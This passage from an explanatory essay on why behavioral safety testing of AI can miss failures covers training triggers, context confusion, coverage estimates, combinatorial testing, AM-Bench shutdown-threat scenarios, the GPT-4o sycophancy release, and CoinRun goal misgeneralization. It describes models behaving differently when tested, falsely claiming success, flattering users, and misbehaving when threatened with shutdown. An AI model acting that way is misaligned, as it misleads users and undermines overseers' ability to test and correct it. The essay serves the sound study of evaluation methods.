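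Dubiński and colleagues trained ten models on the same data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." In nine of the ten, this largely or completely suppressed the Hitler persona when there was no system prompt. When they put the instruction back, those nine claimed to be Hitler almost every time. Instructions with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters," also revived the persona at substantial rates, as did some that shared only a few words with the original.

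With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of the models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90 percent of the time, although they differed only in their random seeds. A list of triggers for one model could therefore be wrong for another. However, a second inoculation instruction produced much narrower triggers, limited to close paraphrases, and Dubiński and colleagues treat the two cases as illustrations of what can happen. Other changes to training weakened the cues. In a separate test with false answers to trivia questions, the training instruction made GPT-4.1 misaligned 21.6 percent of the time if it had learned from another model's answers, and 11.6 percent if it had learned from its own.

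### Good examples that do harm elsewhere

Removing bad examples from the training data would prevent the failures described so far, but some failures come from data with nothing wrong in it. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained models on behavior that was appropriate in one subject and tested them in another where it would be wrong. For example, it is good advice to keep research data so that others can reproduce the results, but bad advice to keep the sensitive data of an app's users.

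Researchers fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 examples for each of three subjects. Another language model judged the answers. The table gives the lowest and highest misalignment rates among the four models on the matching questions.

| Appropriate training examples | Matching test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing farm animals by sex | Gender equality among people | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
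| Keeping or sharing research data and code | Users' privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of dangerous acts | People's physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Broad tests gave little sign of this. On the eight questions used to detect emergent misalignment, no model's misalignment rate exceeded 2 percent. On two larger sets of harmless questions, the rate was at most 6.2 percent, with some increases of a few points. Training on one of the three subjects usually had little effect on the other two. The one clear exception was the smallest Llama model, whose misalignment on privacy questions rose from 2.4 to 13 percent after it trained on the accounts of dangerous acts.

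Bakman and colleagues trace the effect to similarity inside the network. Questions about research data and about users' data produce similar internal activity before fine-tuning, so an update that changes the response to one tends to change the other. When they reduced this similarity during training, misalignment fell substantially in most settings. Rewording the test questions to share fewer words with the training data lowered the rates somewhat but did not remove the effect. A tester couldn't find the affected questions just by searching for shared vocabulary.

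The remedy works only for someone who already knows where the problem is. For privacy, adding 50 good answers about users' data to the 1,000 training examples returned misalignment to its original level, but adding as many as 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably reduce it.

It is hard to say how common context confusion is, because the researchers looked for it where they expected to find it. A language model wrote the training examples and test questions as matching pairs, and the researchers then had the questions made harder. They also found the effect using Dolly, an existing set of instructions and answers. They selected 391 examples that involved choosing between options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tire. Models trained on these gave more unfair answers to questions about groups of people, such as which job applicants to avoid, than models trained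 on 391 random Dolly examples. But the researchers also wrote these test questions to match the training examples.

### Systems that pass the same tests

The original GPT-4o and the model trained on poisonous fish recipes both had clean results on the ordinary questions. The difference between them showed up in the sea-themed versions. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a general result about such pairs. A history is a sequence of inputs and responses, and a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each response. The result makes three assumptions:

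- Testers observe the system in only a finite set of histories.
- A policy can depend on information that is correlated with being in a test.
- There are two policies that behave identically in every tested history but differ in some others.

No behavioral test confined to those histories can then do better than a guess at which of the two policies a system has. The probability of a history depends on the probabilities of the tester's inputs and of the system's responses. Within the tests, these are the same for both policies, so any given set of results is equally likely under either one.

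The third assumption nearly states the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro also does not claim that verification is always impossible. The practical question is how often training produces such pairs. They should be less common if Pope is right that networks behave similarly on similar inputs, but the fish recipes suggest that training can produce something close to such a pair even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

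Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that must cross a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava everywhere. A second has learned to navigate by the guardrails and gets lost without them. A third takes a dangerous shortcut to save steps whenever they are missing. All three can pass every test. The testers had no reason to list guardrails as a relevant feature because guardrails never varied. Researchers have found that language models can respond to signs of being tested, so the test setting itself may be another relevant feature that stays constant during testing.

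The same paper gives a limit on how far behavior can differ between tests and use. Let $R$ record whether the system is being tested or used, with each equally likely, and let $Z$ be everything the system can observe. The mutual information $I(Z;R)$ measures how much the observations reveal about which it is. Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2\,I(Z;R)},$$

where $V$ is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any action or group of actions. If tests look exactly like use, $I(Z;R)$ is zero and so is $V$. Now suppose that the only difference is that 5 percent of requests in use are of kinds missing from the tests. Then $I(Z;R)$ is about 0.018 (using natural logarithms), and the formula allows a difference of up to 19 percentage points. The true maximum in this case is 5 points, since the system can behave differently only on the missing 5 percent. The formula is loose, but it does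 give testers a reason to copy real use as closely as they can.

### Estimating what is missing

Testers can estimate how much use falls outside their list without knowing what is missing. Suppose the company that runs the office assistant logs 10,000 requests and sorts them into kinds. Some kinds, such as moving a meeting, turn up hundreds of times, while 400 kinds turn up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, puts the share of use in kinds that are not in the log at

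$$\hat u=\frac{N_1}{N}=\frac{400}{10{,}000}=4\%,$$

where $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen once and $N$ is the number of requests.

This estimate can be justified by removing each request from the log in turn and checking whether another of its kind remains. For 400 of the 10,000 requests, none does, so each of those would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next request should be new about as often, so there is about a 4 percent chance that its kind is not yet in the log, which already includes the 400 kinds seen once.

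The estimate doesn't measure how harmful those requests are. At 10,000 requests a day, 4 percent is 400. The estimate from the log would be the same whether all 400 were odd ways of booking lunch or ten of them asked the assistant to delete a shared folder because of an instruction inside a file.

Like any coverage figure, the estimate also depends on how someone sorts the requests. Sorting by topic would group a message from a user bored on a fishing trip with other messages from bored users. The trigger for the model trained on fish recipes could then appear in a kind of situation that testers had marked as seen and tested. Sorting by topic, setting and format would separate the fishing trip, but might leave 6,000 kinds that appear only once, which would make the estimate 60 percent.

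The log must also be representative of later requests, which it won't be if usage changes or an attacker chooses the inputs. A new system has no log, so its developers would have to use requests from a trial release or a similar product.

### Extending the list by search

Programs can also generate situations that testers did not think of, as SURF does for misplaced behavior. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, used this approach to check existing safety tests for AI agents that act through tools such as email and online shopping. Their method, SafeAudit, measures how much unsafe behavior remains after an agent receives rules that prevent every failure in an existing benchmark:

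1. A language model turns each benchmark case into a safety rule. An algorithm chooses a small set of rules that together prevent all the benchmark's failures, and a person removes duplicates. This leaves between 7 and 20 rules for each environment, such as email or travel booking.
2. A language model that knows the agent's tools lists 25 ways in which a chain of tool calls could go wrong, and writes 20 realistic requests for each.
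3. The agent attempts the 500 requests with the rules added to its instructions one at a time. After each addition, the requests that it now handles safely drop out.
4. The uncovered rate is the share of the 500 that are still unsafe at the end.

In one example of failure used to guide the search, a user asks the agent to forward the quarterly financial results to the head of billing. The contact search returns two people with that title, one of whom is an outside contractor, and the agent sends the confidential file to the contractor without asking. The twelve features listed earlier for the office assistant include confidential documents and outside recipients, but not a contact search that returns two matches.

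The table gives the lowest and highest uncovered rates across four environments from each of three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 51.8–69.6% | 52.2–63.2% | 11.0–27.8% |
| AgentHarm | 12.8–18.6% | 6.4–10.4% | 12.2–19.6% |
| ToolSafety | 41.6–78.0% | 5.6–30.2% | 10.2–34.6% |

Chen and colleagues summarize the gap as more than 20 percent, but every figure for AgentHarm is below that. Among newer models, uncovered rates in five Agent-SafetyBench environments ranged from 6.6 to 13.4 percent for GPT-5 and from 27.8 to 46.4 percent for the open model Qwen3-32B.

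An uncovered rate measures more than gaps in a benchmark. It also counts cases where an agent ignores a rule that applies or fails to see that it applies, and Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its skill at applying rules to new cases. Their main judge is about 91.5 percent accurate, so its mistakes could account for a fair part of rates as low as GPT-5's. With a different judge, the rate for GPT-4o mini in the email environment fell from 56.4 to 45.8 percent. The rate is also a share of requests that a program wrote to cause trouble, so it can't be used to estimate $u$, the share of real use that the list misses.

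SafeAudit's search finds unsafe cases that people had left out. It had a higher uncovered rate than two simpler ways of generating tests in 31 of 36 comparisons. In most environments, a language model classified more than half of the unsafe cases SafeAudit found as following patterns absent from the original benchmark.

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of generated requests from 10 to 100 in two environments. The uncovered rate rose with the number of requests and then leveled off. The search may still be finding new failures at that point. If the rate levels off at 50 percent, the next 100 requests will bring another 50 unsafe cases, though these may repeat patterns already found. The Good-Turing estimate can help predict how many will be new, since a search in which many patterns have turned up only once probably has more to find. But it predicts what the program will generate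 next, which may not resemble what the company's staff will ask.

An adaptive search like SURF needs a first failure to work from. Suppose a program spreads 10,000 prompts evenly over 1,000 themes, one of which is the sea, and a model gives misaligned answers to 5 percent of sea-themed prompts. The model has a 60 percent chance of answering all ten sea-themed prompts safely. If the sea is not among the themes, the program may never find the problem.

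Dubiński and colleagues think that people who don't know about the bad training data are unlikely to guess its cues, and that testing every possible trigger may be impractical. Developers who have the data can narrow the search by adding cues from each data set to ordinary questions, as the researchers did in these experiments. With 300 data sets, three cues from each and eight questions, that would take 7,200 prompts. These tests would probably expose the coding cue, but they could easily miss an instruction that means the opposite of one used in training. They might also miss context confusion altogether, because its harmful answers concern a subject the training data never mentions.

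## Conditions and drives that act together

Even with a complete list of situations, testers must decide which conditions to test together. The argument for checking one situation at a time assumes that drives act separately, or that testers can predict their combined effect from separate tests.

### Two kinds of combination

Triggering a drive may require several features of a situation at once. Suppose the office assistant's drive to avoid admitting failure becomes active only when a step has failed and the user has also asked for a progress report. A tester who tries these two features one at a time never sees the drive.

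Several active drives may also produce an act that none of them would favor alone. Suppose a step has failed and a manager wants a report. The assistant can report the failure, postpone the report or falsely claim success. The drive to please the user favors a prompt answer, and the drive to avoid admitting failure favors delay. The table gives invented scores for each action and the probabilities calculated from them with the earlier formula.

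| Action | Pleasing the user only | Avoiding admission only | Both drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the failure | 3 (71%) | 0 (4%) | 3 (21%) |
| Claim success | 2 (26%) | 2 (26%) | 4 (58%) |
| Postpone the report | 0 (4%) | 3 (71%) | 3 (21%) |

Each drive alone makes the false claim the second most likely action, but with both active it becomes the most likely. A tester who recorded only the most common action in each separate test would not have expected this. Because the scores add, the change can be predicted from the full set of probabilities from those tests. Multiplying the two probabilities for each action, then rescaling the results to sum to 1, gives 58 percent for the false claim.

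An interaction, in the strict sense, is an effect of conditions or drives acting together that their separate effects do not predict. A drive that needs two features to trigger it meets this definition, but the false claim does not if the scores add. The two cases can look the same to a tester, because in both the assistant misbehaves when a failed step and a request for a report coincide. But the tester can calculate the joint effect instead of testing for it only if they can activate each drive alone and know how the drives combine.

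### Covering every pair in seven tests

The assistant's twelve features form 66 pairs. Each feature can be present or absent, so each pair has four settings, for a total of 264. Any one test covers 66 of these settings, one for each pair. A covering array arranges the tests so that they repeat settings as little as possible. The table shows an array for four of the features.

| Test | Urgent | Confidential | Outside recipient | Failed step |
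|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |

Urgency and confidentiality are both absent in test 1 and both present in tests 2 and 3. Test 4 has only urgency, and test 5 has only confidentiality. Every other pair of features also appears in all four combinations, because each feature is missing from a different one of the last four tests. Changing one feature at a time would also take five tests but would cover only three quarters of the combinations.

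For twelve features, test 1 again has none of them. Testers then include each feature in a different set of four of the remaining six tests. Any two of these sets share at least two tests, and each contains a test that the other lacks, so every pair of features appears in all four settings. There are 15 ways to choose four tests from six, so seven tests are enough for up to 15 features.

*Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* gives the general result, which Kleitman and Spencer proved independently of Katona. The largest number of yes-or-no features for which $N$ tests can cover every pair is

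$$k=\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}.$$

Six tests can cover at most ten features, so twelve features need seven. Published arrays are consistent with the formula. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a five-test array with the fewest tests possible for its number of features, and SageMath's *Covering arrays* includes a check that eight tests cover every pair of 20 features. The number of tests grows so slowly that 18 would be enough for 24,310 features.

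Seven random combinations would cover about 87 percent of the assistant's pair settings on average, so the array's main advantage is that it covers them all. A practical drawback is that the tests other than test 1 average eight unusual features each, and few real requests combine that many.

The array is certain to expose a failure only if a pair of values always triggers it, whatever the other ten features are. Suppose the assistant sends confidential files to outsiders unless the recipient is marked as lacking permission. If every test with a confidential file and an outside recipient also includes that mark, the assistant passes them all. The failure depends on three values: a confidential file, an outside recipient and no mark. Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that any test contains all three.

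Coverage falls quickly as failures depend on more conditions. Any six features have 64 possible settings, and each test covers only one of them, so seven tests can catch at most 7/64, or about 11 percent, of the failures that need six particular values. Catching them all takes at least 64 tests. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the share of untested combinations to help estimate the remaining risk. By that measure, the seven tests cover every setting of each pair of features but leave at least 89 percent of six-feature settings untested.

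### How many conditions a failure needs

Researchers at NIST, including Kuhn, studied real software failures to find out how many conditions had to coincide to cause them. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. A two-factor fault might appear only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. In a NASA database application, 67 percent of failures needed only one specific value to trigger them, 93 percent needed at most two, and 98 percent needed at most three.

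Other programs had somewhat more complicated failures. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the work of Kuhn and colleagues as showing that pairwise tests could detect over 70 percent of faults, and three-way tests about 90 percent. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* lists six studies in which the most complicated failures needed between four and six factors. In one of them, a study of an aircraft collision-avoidance module, researchers had inserted the errors. NIST later reported in *Our Research Program* that all or nearly all failures in thousands of reports involved no more than six variables.

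If every failure needs at most $t$ factors, covering all combinations of $t$ factors is in some sense as good as testing everything. NIST recommends arrays that cover all combinations of four to six factors, but warns that they may miss some defects. Failure reports may also understate how complicated failures can be. A failure that needs ten particular yes-or-no values occurs in only 1 of 1,024 combinations, so users are less likely to encounter it and engineers have fewer cases to diagnose it from.

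The pattern makes sense for ordinary programs, because programmers write rules with few conditions. In 7,685 branching statements from avionics software, the number of conditions per branch had much the same distribution as the number of factors per failure in software that had not yet been tested. A neural network has no such branches for developers to count. Its drives may also restrain one another, so that a failure requires several encouraging conditions and the absence of several restraints. The assistant might leak a file only when six plausible conditions occur together: the file is confidential, the recipient works outside the company, the request is urgent, a senior manager makes it, no person will review it, and nothing marks the recipient as lacking permission.

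Learned systems could also be easier to test than programs, because a drive may act weakly when only some of its triggers are present. Suppose each of six features adds 1.5 to a score that starts at −6, and the assistant leaks the file with probability $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. It leaks the file 95 percent of the time with all six features present, 18 percent with three, and about 5 percent with two. Testers who ran each pair a hundred times would very probably notice the problem. If the drive instead stays off until all six features are present, they would find nothing even after thousands of runs with each pair.

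It is also unclear what counts as a factor. The NIST studies used variables that already existed in the software, but nobody has defined the variables of a written request. Claude Haiku 4.5 always denied that 2.0+5=7 but rarely denied that 2+5.0=7. A tester might attribute that failure to one factor or several, depending on whether they describe the equation by its numbers, its punctuation or the position of each symbol.

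### Altered pictures and altered questions

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how often a trained model fails when two alterations are combined after passing with each one alone. They used 1,500 questions about pictures. Five kinds of alteration, such as blur and a change of brightness, affected the picture, and five affected the question's spelling or layout. Each had four strengths, so every question had 20 altered pictures, 20 altered wordings and 400 combinations of the two. Two annotators checked 300 of the altered wordings and found that all kept the original meaning.

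Four open models gave about 2.6 million answers. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and in all 40 separate tests.

| Model | Questions that passed | Share failing at least one combination | Average share of combinations failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 145 | 61% | 1.0% |
| LLaVA | 550 | 21% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 540 | 29% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 658 | 26% | 0.4% |

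More than a quarter of the questions that passed every separate test failed at least one combined test, but an engineer who looked only at the last column would probably accept the Qwen models.

Each question had 400 chances to fail. If Qwen2.5-VL's failures had been spread evenly, about 87 percent of its questions would have failed at least once. Only 29 percent did, and about three quarters of those failed on two or more combinations. This is consistent with the model being close to changing its answer on some questions, so that two alterations that are harmless alone change it together. In that case the effects may combine in a fairly simple way inside the model, but separate pass-or-fail tests can't show how close it is to failing.

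Most of the failures were repeatable. When Wan and Wang reran all the Qwen models' joint failures, about 90 percent recurred, while fewer than 1 percent of matched passing cases turned into failures. They also reviewed 71 of the most fragile failures by hand and upheld 57 as valid joint failures. The true rates may therefore be a little lower than those in the table.

Testing only the strongest alterations together misses some failures. There are 25 such combinations, one for each pairing of a picture alteration with a text alteration. Of the questions that passed all 25 as well as the separate tests, 14 percent for Qwen2.5-VL and 11 percent for Qwen3-VL still failed on some other combination. In one case, a slight blur and mild character errors changed a correct answer of "Black" to "Brown", though the question had passed the strongest version of both. The program generated each strength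 separately, so stronger errors could fall on different letters, and a harder test of this kind does not include all the easier ones.

Wan and Wang then compared ways of choosing 25 combinations. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that each method found.

| How testers choose 25 combinations | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array | 53% | 57% |
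| Strongest first | 65% | 68% |
| Combinations that most often broke other models | 80% | 80% |

The four factors in the covering arrays were the kind and strength of picture alteration and the kind and strength of text alteration. With 25 tests, the arrays covered every pair of values but only 25 of the 400 complete combinations, and many failures depended on all four factors. Testers could instead treat picture alteration and text alteration as two factors with 20 values each. Every failure would then need only two factors, but pairwise coverage would take all 400 tests. The rule that failures need few factors is therefore of little use until testers choose factors that make it true.

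The most successful method used records of which combinations had made the other three models fail on other pictures. This suggests that such models share some weak points. However, records from one model may be less useful for finding triggers that depend on the details of training. Some of the models that Dubiński and colleagues trained had different triggers even though only their random seeds differed.

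M3-Test used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the failures it measured were wrong answers about pictures rather than drives. It still shows that passing separate tests can be poor evidence of how a model behaves when conditions are combined, even when the conditions are simple and the testers can list all of them.

### Predicting combinations from smaller ones

Testers might not need to run every combination if they could predict the results. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) begins with the case in which alterations act independently. If a model is right 90 percent of the time on dark pictures, 80 percent on blurred ones and 70 percent on enlarged ones, it should be right $0.9\times0.8\times0.7$, or about 50 percent, of the time on pictures with all three alterations. A statistical test can check whether independence is a reasonable assumption by comparing such predictions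 with the results for pairs of alterations.

The program TestifAI can learn how alterations combine. It runs every test with one or two alterations and uses the results to train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. With three alterations at five strengths each, it runs 91 tests (including one with no alteration) and predicts the results of the other 125, which combine all three.

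Arif and colleagues tried this on four image tasks and one language task. The overall error in estimated accuracy was below 7 percent, and TestifAI needed 60 to 80 percent fewer model runs than full testing, partly because it stopped each test once the result had settled. The estimates were less accurate for the hardest cases, which were tests absent from the training data in which all three alterations were at least moderately strong. For these, the error reached 11 percentage points on one task.

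This is good evidence that average performance on many combinations can be predicted from pairs, which supports the third premise for some systems and purposes. But an error of several points is far too large for a safety test of an act that should occur less than 1 percent of the time. TestifAI also predicts how many inputs will fail, not which ones, and M3-Test shows that a low average can hide failures on many different questions.

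No method of this kind can predict a trigger that has no effect on behavior until all its conditions are present. Suppose the assistant deletes a shared folder only when the user is annoyed, a step has failed and the task has already taken many steps. If it behaves perfectly under any one or two of these conditions, a program trained on those results will predict perfect behavior under all three.

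### Searching for combinations

Testers can concentrate on the combinations that look most likely to cause trouble instead of covering all combinations evenly. SURF does this by combining the attributes of prompts that have already produced failures. *STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) compared a similar search with four-way covering tests. Its program describes a prompt by features such as subject, politeness, slang and missing words, and a language model writes a prompt to match. A judge scores the responses, and the program favors the prompts that led to the worst ones. It then swaps features between those prompts, makes random changes and tests the results.

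The STELLAR study tested the safety of six language models using eight features, and in-car navigation assistants using 13 features with more than 11 million combinations. Given the same amount of time, STELLAR found more failures than either four-way or random testing on every system. Its failure rate was on average 2.2 times that of the best alternative in the safety tests and 2.5 times in the navigation tests. In the safety tests, four-way testing did about as well as random testing.

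That result is disappointing for covering arrays, but failures were very common in these experiments. Even on GPT-5-Chat, the most resistant model, 27 percent of STELLAR's safety tests produced a failure, and on Mistral 7B 80 percent did. The navigation tests also counted faults such as wordy answers. A tester can find failures this common without a covering array. The comparison is much weaker evidence about a failure that occurs only with four exact values, because a search has no signal to show that it is close.

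A larger number of failures can also mean more examples of the same few problems. Sorokin and colleagues grouped similar failures and counted how many groups each method had reached. For DeepSeek-V3 in the safety tests, STELLAR reached 79 percent of the groups, four-way testing 88 percent and random testing 89 percent. For GPT-5-Chat, STELLAR was slightly ahead, with 98 percent compared with 96 for each of the others. A tester who wants to know how many kinds of failure exist could reasonably use both a search and an array. (Coverage can also refer to a network's internal features, a subject that Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) survey in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*.)

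### Threat and opportunity

The experiments so far combine blur with typing errors, or slang with missing words. *AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines conditions that are closer to motives. It adapts a theory from criminology that people commit fraud when they face pressure, see an opportunity and can justify the act to themselves. In its scenarios, an AI agent doing ordinary office tasks comes across both a threat, such as a plan to shut it down or take away its tools, and an opportunity to misbehave, for example by deceiving someone or evading a control.

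The 35 scenarios combine each of five threats with each of seven industries. Each of ten models gave 25 responses per scenario, or 875 in total. The researchers then removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table gives the percentage of responses that a judging model classed as misaligned. The last column shows what the joint rate would be if the separate effects of the threat and the opportunity were simply added to the rate with neither.

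| Model | Both | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither | Expected from adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.5 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 0.3 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.3 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 0.5 | 19.9 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 0.8 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 0.3 | 69.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.6 | 14.1 | 35.1 | 0.7 | 48.5 |
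| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 1.1 | 24.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 1.3 | 39.4 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that threats and opportunities together elicit misalignment most reliably in most models. The misalignment rate was highest with both present in seven of the ten models. But two conditions that each increase misalignment will usually increase it more together, even if they don't interact. The joint rate was higher than adding their separate effects would predict in only four models, and for GPT-5.4 the excess was about as large as one would expect from chance. There is reasonable evidence of an extra effect in the other three, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-5.4 mini and nano, adding a threat to an opportunity went with slightly less misbehavior.

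Whether Gemini 3.1 Pro shows an interaction between the threat and the opportunity depends on how one expects separate causes to combine, and adding percentages is only one way to predict the joint rate. If the two were independent causes, the model would misbehave about 57 percent of the time with both present, and its actual rate of 62 percent is higher than that. If each instead added to a score, as in the formula for the office assistant, the predicted rate would be about 99 percent, far above the actual rate.

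These results give less reason to doubt separate testing than M3-Test's do. No model had near-zero rates with the threat alone and the opportunity alone but a high rate with both. Testing only the separate conditions would have shown that DeepSeek-R1 misbehaves, though not how often. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it would have suggested a rate of about 3 percent, when the rate with both was 7 percent. However, these rates are averages over 35 scenarios, which could hide an interaction in one of them.

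AM-Bench also can't show whether the threat and the opportunity act on separate drives. The threat might activate a drive to stay in operation, while the opportunity only provides a way to act on it. The two might also jointly trigger a single drive. Some misbehavior remained even when the researchers removed the opportunity, so the removal probably left other ways to misbehave.

The researchers deliberately gave each scenario only one threat and left combinations of threats to future work. They also did not combine every threat and industry with all seven kinds of opportunity, because some opportunities would not be credible responses to some threats. Covering every pairing of the seven industries and seven opportunities would take at least 49 scenarios, and testing every pair of threats in every industry would take 70 more.

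### Improvements that did harm together

Developers also combine training changes, which can alter the balance between drives. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By that Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

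According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers often test many small adjustments independently, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. The update it describes included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believed the changes had weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

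A made-up example shows how this could happen without any interaction in the strict sense. Suppose the main reward signal gives an honest answer 2 points more than a flattering one, and each of three changes gives the flattering answer an extra 0.8. The honest answer leads by 1.2 points with any one change and by 0.4 with any two, but the flattering answer leads by 0.4 with all three. Four training runs, one with no changes and one with each pair, are enough to cover every on/off combination of any two changes. All four would produce a model that prefers the honest answer, so testers would see the problem only if they also trained a model with all three changes.

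OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it but missed the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would tend to do well. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

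The case is better evidence about the tests than about the exact cause. OpenAI said only that the changes may have combined in this way, and gave no results for models trained with only some of them. It also said that users' saved memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. Afterwards, it began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat such behavior as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

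## Changes after testing

The fourth premise is that the drives and the conditions of use stay as they were during testing. Either can change without the other. The developers may retrain the model, or a company may give the office assistant a new kind of work.

Both changes affect the overall failure rate, which is an average over kinds of situation, weighted by how often each one arises:

$$R=\sum_s \pi(s)\,q(s).$$

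Here $q(s)$ is the system's actual failure rate in situation $s$. If the frequencies become $\pi'(s)$ and the failure rates become $q'(s)$, the overall rate changes by

$$R'-R=\sum_s\big[\pi'(s)-\pi(s)\big]\,q(s)+\sum_s\pi'(s)\,\big[q'(s)-q(s)\big].$$

The first sum is the effect of a different mix of situations, which is one form of distribution shift. The second is the effect of different failure rates within the same kinds of situation.

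### When a rare situation becomes common

Suppose the office assistant almost never fails on routine requests, fails a little more often when a document is confidential, and fails 5 percent of the time when an instruction comes from inside a file. At first, almost no files contain instructions. Then the company starts sending its suppliers' documents through the assistant, many of which contain instructions.

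| Kind of request | Failure rate | Share before | Failures per million requests before | Share after | Failures per million requests after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.001% | 98.99% | 9.9 | 94% | 9.4 |
| Confidential document | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 1% | 10 |
| Instruction inside a file | 5% | 0.01% | 5 | 5% | 2,500 |
| All requests | | 100% | 24.9 | 100% | 2,519.4 |

The overall failure rate has risen about a hundredfold, although the assistant responds to each kind of request exactly as it did before. At 10,000 requests a day, failures have gone from about one every four days to 25 a day. Instructions inside files now cause 99 percent of failures, up from a fifth.

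Testing a random sample of requests would probably have missed this. Before the change, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one instruction inside a file, and testers would have a 78 percent chance of seeing no failures. If they saw none, they would conclude by the rule of three that the assistant fails at most 300 times per million requests. That was true before the change, but the new rate is about eight times that limit. Testing 59 instructions inside files would have given them a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure.

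If no kind of situation becomes more than $k$ times as common, and the failure rate within each kind stays the same, the overall failure rate can rise by a factor of at most $k$. Here $k$ is 500, so the 10,000 clean tests guarantee only that the new rate is below 15 percent, and this bound does not cover entirely new kinds of situations.

Testers who have a separate bound for each kind of situation can put the new frequencies into the formula and get a new overall bound without running more tests. This works only if the failure rate within each kind stays the same. That rate can change even if the model does not, because the inputs within a kind may start to differ from those the testers sampled.

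### A coin that moved

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed how this can happen in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The coin was always at the right end of the training levels, next to a wall, but in the test levels it could be anywhere the player could reach.

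The trained agent generally ignored the coin in the test levels and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning a system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue something other than what its developers rewarded. In training, moving right always led to the coin and was apparently easier to learn. To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall instead, the researchers added a wall that it could pass through. It reached that wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

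A test score can make such an agent look partly successful. A follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13 percent of levels. But an agent can hit the coin by accident on its way to the end, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The small difference may come only from the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The fault is easy to find once someone thinks to move the coin, because an agent that gets the coin 59 percent of the time has about a 96 percent chance of missing it at least once in six levels.

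The game generates a new layout for each training level, but this variety did not help because the coin was always at the end. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably in the test levels, and placing it randomly in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. The maze network needed more variety before it stopped relying on the cheese's usual location.

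A change in proportions can have a similar effect. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. In tests with the original proportions, the agent would simply have seemed good at opening chests.

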